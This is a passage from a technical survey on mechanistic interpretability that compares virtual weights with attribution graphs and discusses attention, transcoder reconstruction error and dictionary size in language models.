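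Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would allow much more pruning. They suspect the problem is using tokens and features as units. If the model has learned a rule such as "a token that ends a word precedes one that begins a word", expressing it takes a huge number of weights between individual tokens but only a few between groups of tokens. Researchers can also train a model to have mostly zero weights from the start, though *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that this makes the model somewhat less capable.

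Results from a toy model suggest that scoring weights jointly might help more than Turner and colleagues expect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model of Olah and colleagues, but its version reliably matched the original's behaviour only when one of the two weight matrices stayed fixed during training. The paper compared raw weights, ERA, TWERA and coactivation frequency with two methods that use the loss. Expected gradients averages the gradient of the loss over many partly ablated versions of the model, and the other method learns a score for each weight by training a mask that keeps a varying number of weights.

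Both methods were much better than the four older scores at finding the weights that mattered. The learned mask did best when many weights were removed together, and at some pruning levels its loss was lower than the unpruned model's because it removed harmful weights first. A score that considers one weight at a time can't account for weights that compensate for each other, as the position weights of the newline feature do. The comparison did not include effectiveness, and the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights.

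### Effectiveness is not agreement on a prompt

The pruning results show that a raw weight is a poor guide to its own effectiveness, but not that virtual weights predict attributions poorly. The weight is one of three factors in the effectiveness formula, along with how strongly and how often the source is active and how probable the target token is. The target's probability plays no part in an attribution to a logit, and how often the source is active doesn't affect its attribution on a prompt where it is active. Target probability and source frequency can therefore greatly change the order of effectiveness while the weights and attributions on each prompt still agree, as they do for "IN".

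Averaging also hides differences between prompts. Suppose two features have the same weight to a logit, and the logit's token is equally probable whenever either feature is active. One feature is active on 1% of tokens with an activation of 1, and the other on 0.01% of tokens with an activation of 10. The average squared activation is 0.01 for both, so the two weights are equally effective. On a prompt where both features are active, the rarer one contributes ten times as much to the logit.

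Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness is quite similar in practice to ERA and TWERA, which are also averages over a dataset. They plotted about 27,000 weights to compare effectiveness with an adapted form of expected attribution. They had to adapt it partly because ERA counts a source only when the target is active, and a logit has no inactive state. Without the change, ERA would multiply all the direct weights from "IN" by the same number and leave "utions" at the top.

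The one-layer model would also be poorly suited to testing agreement on single prompts. Each token position has one current token and one position number, so only two of the 5,120 possible direct inputs to a feature are active at a time, and a rank correlation over two items can only be 1 or −1. All other input reaches the feature through attention. A fairer test needs at least two layers of features, so that a target feature can receive direct input from dozens of active sources.

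### Can one layer stand for many?

The strongest reason to expect similar results in larger models is that the "IN" example does not depend on the transcoder. Tokens and logits are natural units, and the weight between them is a product of the model's own matrices, so a poor choice of features can't explain the large weight to "utions". Larger language models also pass information from many tokens and features through a residual stream with fewer dimensions, so they should have interference weights for the same reason. Turner and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly to make this argument as simple as possible.

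The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and more training could change the pattern of interference. When Olah and colleagues trained their simplest toy model for longer, the useful weights in two separately trained copies became almost identical, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed between copies. The ratio of features to dimensions also matters. It is 16 to 1 here and can be far higher in dictionaries for large models. Turner and colleagues also note that some of their transcoder's features, and probably the model's attention heads, respond to several unrelated things, so more specific units might need fewer connections.

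In deeper models, unlike the one-layer model, a feature in an early layer can also influence the output through long chains of other features, and normalisation rescales the stream along the way. Every feature in the one-layer model feeds the logits directly, so estimating its effect on the output takes one multiplication. With many layers, the estimate would have to follow the effect through every later layer. Turner and colleagues say their scores, apart from weights into the logits, do not scale well to the largest models, and they recommend further work on substitutes that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA.

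Some evidence from deeper models fits the uneven distribution of effects. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single parameters to zero in four models, including the six-layer Pythia-70M, and measured the change in loss. They report that the effects span four orders of magnitude in every model, although none of the parameters they sampled from Pythia-70M changed the loss by as much as 0.0001. However, they tested individual entries in the models' original matrices, and a virtual weight combines many such entries.

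Anthropic has also tested whether data-weighted connections indicate a feature's effect on the output in a large model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two cross-layer transcoder features that both activate on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass. Both features activate on similar texts and directly promote words for green, but suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. Their highest-TWERA connections explain the difference. The first feature connects to features for naming colours in several languages, and the second to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the question asks for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

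Anthropic repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, its average score was 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the feature's main TWERA connections instead improved it to 0.381. With four candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 moves the right feature up by about a quarter of a place. Anthropic did not include a list of connections ranked by raw virtual weight, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from weighting the connections by coactivation.

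## The share of attribution that passes through attention

TWERA, like ERA and the raw virtual weight, leaves out what one feature contributes to another through attention heads. No published study appears to report what share of a graph's attribution these contributions make up, either for edges within one position or for edges between positions. However, the residual-direct share of any edge between two positions is exactly zero, because only attention moves information between positions.

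### How a head moves a feature's output

Suppose a feature is active on the word "Sally", and a head in a later layer attends to that word from the end of the prompt. The feature writes its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream at "Sally". The head multiplies the stream there by its value matrix $W_V$, which compresses it into a much shorter vector. It scales that vector by the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the last position draws on "Sally". Finally, it multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the stream at the last position, where a target feature can read it. Apart from normalisation, the contribution through head $h$ is

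$$a_s\;\alpha_h(q,p)\;\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\cdot W_O^h W_V^h f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\big),$$

where $p$ is the source's position, $q$ is the target's position and $\alpha_h(q,p)$ is the attention weight.

The product in brackets is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.4 and the source's activation is 5, the source contributes 1.8 when the attention weight is 0.9 and only 0.1 when it is 0.05. An attention weight is never negative, so the contribution through any one head always has the same sign. But an edge can pass through many heads. If a second head has a product of −0.6, and the attention weights are 0.8 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the edge is +1.3. Swapping the two weights makes it −2.2. The source can therefore excite the target on one prompt and inhibit it on another, even if each feature's activation is the same on both.

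*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that only attention connects different positions, so it carries the whole interaction between features at different tokens. A feature for "Sally" and a feature for saying "Sally" at a later token have a virtual weight, but changing that weight would not change the prompt-specific edge between them.

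Most of the possible edges in a graph connect different token positions, and so pass through attention. In a prompt of *n* tokens, information can flow between *n*(*n*+1)/2 pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself, and only *n* of these pairs are within one position. If every token has the same number of active features, same-position edges make up about 18% of the possible edges in a ten-token prompt and 2% in a 100-token prompt. These percentages don't measure how much attribution the edges carry. Attention heads often concentrate on a few tokens, so most cross-position edges could be tiny, and a small number of same-position edges could carry most of the total attribution.

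### How to calculate the missing shares

Existing graph tools record nearly everything the calculation needs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, builds a graph of tokens by summing the attributions between all the features at each pair of tokens. The same grouping could separate attribution within a token position from attribution between positions. Taking absolute values before summing would be safer, because positive and negative edges between two tokens can cancel.

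Each same-position edge must then be split further, into a residual-direct part and a part that came through attention. The residual-direct part is the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weight and the normalisation factor, and the rest came through attention. The calculation should use unpruned graphs of ordinary text, since pruning could remove more of the attribution from one route than from the other.

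The closest published measurement comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They trained GPT-2 further, with a penalty on the number of attention links between tokens, until only 0.22% of the links remained active. Its loss barely changed, from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse models. They measured how much each head contributed to each edge by calculating the edge as usual, recalculating it with the head blocked, and taking the difference.

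In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between individual tokens than the original to account for 90% of the contributions to an edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of what the features for "large" contributed to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The fixed weights through each head would therefore explain little of this connection in the original model without the attention weights of dozens of heads.

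Draye and colleagues report how the attention contribution divides among heads, but not how large it is compared with the residual-direct contribution. Adding up the scores of single heads would not give the total attention contribution, because a path through two heads counts towards both scores. A small change to their procedure, blocking every head at once, would leave exactly the residual-direct part and so give the missing share.

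### Two prompts that attribution graphs fail to explain

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so even a complete list of shares would not explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, and give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model repeats the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges show that the earlier "Sally" led to the output, but the graph doesn't show that the model copied this word rather than another because it followed "Aunt".

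The second prompt asks in which year the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", a feature for saying "B" and a direct path from the letter. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers suspected that they guide attention towards the right option, but could not confirm this from the graph.

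In both cases, a reader would not know how the model reached its answer even if the attributions perfectly matched a set of fixed weights through the relevant heads. Predicting attributions accurately is therefore less useful on these prompts than on prompts where the MLPs do the important computation.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues set out to fill this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and the stream at the position it attends to (the key side), with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. They describe the stream at each layer with a sparse autoencoder, so that each side becomes a sum of features, and multiply out:

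$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_p=\sum_{i,j}a_i(q)\,a_j(p)\,\big(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j\big)+\text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the decoder vectors of a query-side and a key-side feature. Each term is a fixed weight multiplied by two activations, so attention scores have something like virtual weights between pairs of features. However, many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix, and therefore these weights, depend on how far apart the two tokens are.

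A position's attention weight depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across positions. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.12 if it scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

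The analysis also required identifying which heads carried each edge of a graph. This is hard with transcoders because a contribution can pass through chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features at the same position with five attention layers between them have 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible paths, because a path can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer. Features at different positions have more, because each chain can also pass through any of the tokens between them.

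Kamath and colleagues avoid chains of attention heads by building the graph from features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The attention part of an edge is a sum over the heads in that layer. Each head's term, which they call its head loading, is proportional to its attention weight and to a fixed product of its OV matrix with the two features' vectors.

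Without transcoders, the contribution through an MLP is no longer linear, so a contribution measured on one prompt may not hold for others. This is an awkward tradeoff for global weights, because the method supplies fixed quantities for what a head moves and where it attends but gives up the fixed connections through MLPs that made transcoders attractive.

### What the case studies found

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of attention heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the output position. Their attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from features that mark the name of an aunt or uncle, active on both the query and key sides. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the key side, changing only the attention scores of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead.

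This intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when these stop attending. A fixed list of the heads behind a connection could therefore miss heads that matter only when others stop attending.

The mark on "Sally" arises similarly. Earlier heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". They attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". When the name is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" also matches one for a token that comes after "Mary". This match adds to the score separately from the aunt-or-uncle match.

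In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that carry the "B" generally tend to attend to correct answers because of a query-side bias. This tendency is stronger when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the correct-answer features on option B while strengthening them on A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

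In the attribution graph for the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est "" (the opposite of "small" is), edges run from features for smallness to features for largeness. A limited set of attention heads carries these edges, and query-side features for "opposite" help determine whether the heads attend. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model output synonyms of "small" instead. The OV matrices that turn "small" into "large" are the same on every prompt, but they should contribute much less when a sentence merely mentions something small.

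The clearest case of attention determining which connections are used is a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" if the colour is yellow and "No" if it is red. Features on "banana" provide strong input to a later feature representing plausible properties of things in the yellow prompt, and to one representing discordant statements in the red prompt. The source features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different targets.

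The difference comes from the attention heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads seem to check sums, attending differently to the second number in "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". A ranking of the banana features' targets based only on fixed weights would be the same whether the prompt said yellow or red.

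These case studies use one model and a few prompts that Kamath and colleagues chose because attention was likely to matter. They show how far attention can redirect a connection, but not how often it does so on ordinary text.

### Replacing attention with sparse features

Another approach gives attention its own features, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes early experiments at Anthropic with multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads at one position and writes at another, moving between them according to a fixed combination of the model's attention head patterns. The features for induction mostly rely on known induction heads.

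When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret. This suggests that a single meaningful connection is often spread over several heads. Computing a separate global weight for every head would then split the connection into pieces that might each look unimportant or senseless.

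They also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and added those features to graphs made with cross-layer transcoders. The graphs then showed the layer and position where attention acted. But the heads that contribute to each feature vary from prompt to prompt, so these features are less useful for global analysis than multi-token transcoders.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, has released the most complete replacement of this kind. It uses Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with a much larger set of sparsely active heads, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The paper combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited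 to show much else.

The newer version covers the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could now build these graphs for any prompt. Attention features appear as nodes beside the transcoder features. For each attention feature, the site lists the query-side and key-side features that contribute most to its attention score, both individually and in pairs.

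This brings fixed weights back into the connections between tokens. If Lorsa feature $k$ reads from direction $r_k$ and writes to direction $w_k$, the contribution that source $s$ makes to target $t$ through it is

$$a_s\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\cdot r_k\big)\;\alpha_k(q,p)\;\big(w_k\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big),$$

again leaving normalisation aside. Both products in brackets are ordinary virtual weights, one into the attention feature and one out of it. Only the activation and the attention weight $\alpha_k(q,p)$ depend on the prompt. Sources on the same token share the attention weight, so it can't change their order as inputs to feature $k$. It can change the order of sources on different tokens.

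Graphs of this kind could also give the missing share directly. If every attention output is either a Lorsa feature or an error node, the edges between transcoder features contain only residual-direct contributions, so adding up a target's inputs by node type would show how much came from attention. The result would still depend on how well the replacement works. Kamath and colleagues tried both multi-token transcoders and features of attention outputs, and found that errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

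### Connections between whole heads

There is stronger evidence for fixed weights at the level of whole heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores how well the output of one component lines up with the input of a later one, using only the model's weights. If the first component writes through matrix $W$ and the second reads through matrix $R$, their coupling is

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

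where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling lies between 0 and 1. For two single neurons, it is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A later head can use an earlier one's output in its queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they spanned. He then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, although the clustering used no text.

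To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, so the fall in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The weights therefore revealed heads that help with copying but were missed by tests of individual heads.

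This is a success for analysis without prompts, but it doesn't measure agreement between features. A head can carry thousands of features, and the coupling averages over all the directions the head writes. The coupling also has no sign and doesn't account for activations or attention weights. The ablation removes everything the 30 heads do, so it can't show whether the strongest couplings carried the most information on any prompt. Wang describes the map as showing which channels the weights permit, not how much those channels are used.

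Some of the map's connections also lie outside attribution graphs. For every induction head, the strongest connection into its keys comes from a head that attends to the previous token. Connections into keys affect where a head attends, which attributions hold fixed. Connections into values are the ones that matter for attribution, because they form chains of heads that pass information along. In GPT-2 small, 65% of head pairs have weaker value connections than randomly oriented heads would, and 25% have stronger ones. Long chains may therefore carry less attribution than their enormous number suggests, although a few strong ones could matter.

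The map's results for neurons are closer to a test of virtual weights, since each neuron, like a per-layer transcoder feature, reads one direction and writes one direction. Wang found that among neuron pairs with a coupling of at least 0.5, the median absolute correlation between activations on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Strong fixed connections thus tend to join neurons whose activity is related. But the correlation doesn't measure how much one neuron contributes to the other, and both could be responding to the same earlier input. Transcoder features could be added to the map in the same way as neurons, but Wang leaves that to future work.

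## Reconstruction error and dictionary size

Virtual weights cannot account for a contribution from an error node, because the node's vector, unlike a feature's decoder vector, changes from prompt to prompt. A contribution that passes through attention at least starts from a feature. A larger dictionary makes the error nodes' contributions smaller, but it also changes the features and therefore the virtual weights.

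### What an error node adds to a target

An attribution graph has one error node for each layer and token position. For a cross-layer transcoder, the node at layer $\ell$ holds the vector

$$\varepsilon^{\ell}(x) = y^{\ell}(x) - \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}(x),$$

which is the MLP's output on this prompt minus everything the features wrote to it. A target in a later layer at the same position receives $n_t\,\big(\varepsilon^{\ell}(x)\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big)$ from it along the residual stream. Attention heads can also carry the error to targets at later positions.

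An error vector can change in both direction and length from one prompt to the next. If the target's encoder vector is (1, 0), an error of (0.5, 0.2) adds 0.5 to the target's input, while an error of (−0.5, 0.2) subtracts 0.5. The weights between features can't predict this effect, because the error is what remains after subtracting all the features' contributions.

Some errors may be systematic. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, point out that an older way of training sparse autoencoders makes activations too small. If a transcoder had this fault, its errors would contain multiples of the active features' decoder vectors. A researcher could predict that part of the error by scaling the activations up, but the rest would still be unpredictable.

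Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher who traces a target's input back to one cannot trace it any further. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues suggested adding such nodes to account for both the transcoder's error and any paths their search had left out.

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. If these percentages measure squared error, as the training loss does, the error vector is typically about 34% as long as the quantity being reconstructed for the 18-layer model and 47% as long for Haiku. How much of the error reaches a target depends on the angle between the error and the target's encoder vector, so the percentages are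 not shares of attribution.

Errors of this size affect the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model on the largest CLT's reconstructions without adding the errors back. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out easy predictions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders, where removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

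### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. Both start from the scaling that the researchers use for pruning, in which the absolute inputs to every node add up to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{u'\to v}|}.$$

The strength of a path is the product of these normalised edges, and a node's influence $B_v$ is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The output itself has an influence of 1. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and token embeddings. Zhuo and colleagues write the scores as

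$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_v f_v}{\sum_v B_v}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{\text{embeddings } e} B_e,$$

where the sums for completeness cover the nodes that have inputs.

Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose the output takes 90% of its input from one feature, that feature takes 90% from a second feature, and the second takes 90% from a token embedding, with error nodes supplying the rest. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

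The definitions imply an exact relation between the two:

$$\frac{1-\text{replacement}}{1-\text{completeness}} = \text{average number of edges on a path to the output}.$$

This is 2.71 in the example because some paths start at an error node partway along. Longer paths therefore lower replacement even if errors account for the same share at every step.

Both scores count an edge from a feature in full, whether its attribution came along the residual stream or through attention heads, so neither measures the residual-direct share. In a graph with a completeness of 0.9, residual-direct contributions from features could make up anywhere from almost none to almost 90% of a typical node's input. The scores also don't involve virtual weights, so the weights could rank attributions badly even in a graph with no errors. Completeness does put a rough limit on what the weights could explain. If it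 is 0.9, the weights cannot explain about a tenth of the absolute input to an influential node.

### One example and several averages

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures come from one pair of example graphs, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The averages over 260 prompts appear only in a chart. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the chart by saying that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement among their methods.

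The two designs can differ much more on one score than on the other because errors enter at every node, and paths in the per-layer graph pass through more nodes. In this example, errors take a similar share at each node, 20% with the CLT and 22% with the per-layer transcoders. If the scores follow the definitions above, paths average about 2.0 edges in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. Completeness is the more relevant score for predicting the inputs to a single target, and the CLT has little advantage on it for this prompt.

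Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs for a larger open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 100 prompts. Each CLT has 32,768 features in each of the model's 36 layers, about 1.2 million in total, but they differ in how they select active features. Average completeness ranged from 0.889 to 0.902, and average replacement from 0.577 to 0.617. In the best CLT, error nodes supplied about 10% of the input to influential nodes, but 38% of the influence on the output began at an error node.

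Scores for smaller models tend to be higher. In *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their CLTs explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, similar to the 73% Zhuo and colleagues reached with their best method. Similar reconstruction errors can therefore occur with quite different error shares in the graph, although the two groups also used different models.

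Several factors unrelated to the transcoder also affect the scores. Pruning lowers them because the features it removes count as errors. In one acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a version of the scores from Neuronpedia that counts only the features a researcher has put into groups, so a low score may reflect an incomplete grouping. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs of sparse-autoencoder features on 300 conversations and found that both scores rose as the conversations got longer, though the reason is unclear.

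### Better reconstruction does not always help

A transcoder with a smaller reconstruction error usually has a higher replacement score. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) collects replications from several organisations. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures were closely related within each transcoder design, but the relationship differed between designs.

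One design adds a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to the reconstructed output. This lowered the reconstruction error, but at a given error the replacement score was worse than without it. Lindsey and colleagues think the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip connection carries counts toward the reconstruction, but only the part that came from features counts toward the replacement score.

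Training a set of GPT-2 transcoders directly on the model's predictions reduced the divergence between the original model's predictions and those made without error nodes from 0.33 to 0.20, but hardly changed reconstruction error. The replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the output more closely did not reduce the influence of the error nodes.

The number of active features also affects the replacement score. Among the four CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, the one with the worst reconstruction error, 32.2%, had the second-best replacement score. It activated 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the CLT with the best score, so more of the influence could pass through features.

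### Where the errors are largest

An average over a whole model can hide large differences in reconstruction error between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in every layer, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Letting the CLT divide the same total of 360 active features among the layers shifted some to the middle layers, with an average of 14.4 in layer 16, but lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Targets that depend heavily on those layers probably receive more of their input from errors than the average completeness suggests, though Zhuo and colleagues don't report completeness by layer.

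Reconstruction error can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, using a prompt with scrambled and randomly capitalised letters, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features at the end of the prompt got their input. They found this unsurprising because the text was so unlike the CLT's usual input. But someone checking a model's safety would want an explanation of its behaviour on this kind of prompt.

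Lindsey and colleagues had this difficulty more widely, and say that graphs often contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

### More features reduce the error slowly

The obvious way to reduce reconstruction error is to use a larger dictionary. In the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model, the error fell as the dictionary grew, while the number of active features stayed roughly the same. Average completeness and replacement scores also improved, with "large but diminishing returns".

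Zhuo and colleagues measured how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows for Qwen3-8B. They kept 360 features active per token and varied the dictionary from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. The error was proportional to dictionary size raised to the power −0.16, so each doubling of the dictionary lowered it by about 11%. If this held far beyond the range they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features and create about 5,800 times as many feature pairs. Doubling the number of active features instead lowered the error by about 9%. That adds no virtual weights, but it makes each prompt's graph more crowded.

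### Narrower features and rarer pairs

Larger dictionaries also tend to have more specialised features, an effect known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some, and the features appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

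Splitting features multiplies the connections between them. Suppose one general source feature feeds one general target feature, and a larger dictionary splits each into four features for different contexts, so that one virtual weight becomes 16. If only one of the four sources and one of the four targets are active on a given prompt, 15 of the 16 weights play no part in it. A researcher reading the weights would have to work out that all 16 are versions of one connection.

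The smallest CLT for the 18-layer model has 300,000 features and the largest has 10 million, which gives the largest about 1,100 times as many feature pairs. With 88 features active per token, the average feature is active once in about 3,400 tokens in the smaller dictionary and once in 114,000 in the larger. If two average features were independent, they would both be active on about one token in 12 million in the smaller dictionary and one in 13 billion in the larger. Related features coactivate far more often than this, but measuring how a typical pair behaves would still take much more text with the larger dictionary.

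Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Such a feature could have a large virtual weight to a United States feature, yet contribute nothing when the text mentions New York, because it would be inactive. This exception can't be seen from the virtual weight, which doesn't depend on when the source feature is active.

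Researchers often deal with splitting by grouping similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues say this takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism applies to other prompts, because each prompt may activate different members of a group. Smaller dictionaries would reduce splitting but leave more of the computation in error nodes.

Splitting could even make weights better predictors for active sources. Suppose a general feature has a weight of 0.5 into a target, and its activation is 2 in legal texts and 10 in recipes. Its attributions are 1 and 5, but multiplying the weight by the average activation of 6 gives 3, which is wrong for both. If one feature covers legal texts and another covers recipes, each feature's typical activation gives the right attribution. Agreement among active sources could therefore improve with dictionary size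 while agreement over all possible sources gets worse.

### Which features come back after retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, say that neither feature splitting nor absorption appears by default in the transcoders they trained. This doesn't directly contradict the "during" result, which came from a cross-layer transcoder with many more features, whereas they worked mainly with per-layer transcoders. They also did find narrow features. Many of their transcoder features closely match a single MLP neuron, but in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron.

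Their results raise a different concern about large dictionaries. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in dictionary | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of all activations |
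|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

A dictionary about 32 times as large had only 2.2 times as many shared features. A virtual weight depends on two features, so it is even less likely to recur than a single feature. If other layers behaved the same way, both features would be shared in about 9% of feature pairs between two small dictionaries, but in only about 0.04% between two of the largest.

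In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, the encoder vectors of features that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Part of every virtual weight into such a feature therefore comes from the random initialization. The size of this effect depends on the training method, since most of the active features in a transcoder that used JumpReLU moved much further from their starting values.

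Weights can predict attributions within one dictionary even when its features are unstable, because both come from the same vectors. But if the dictionary were retrained, many of the weights and attributions would connect different features, even though the language model had not changed. Good agreement between weights and attributions would then be weaker evidence that the weights describe the model itself.

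### Agreement has not been measured against size

No published study appears to have measured how well virtual weights predict attributions at different dictionary sizes. Zhuo and colleagues varied the dictionary size but calculated completeness and replacement scores at only one size. Ameisen and colleagues calculated both scores at several sizes, but did not compare attributions with virtual weights. They also found that larger CLTs were slightly less faithful in perturbation experiments.

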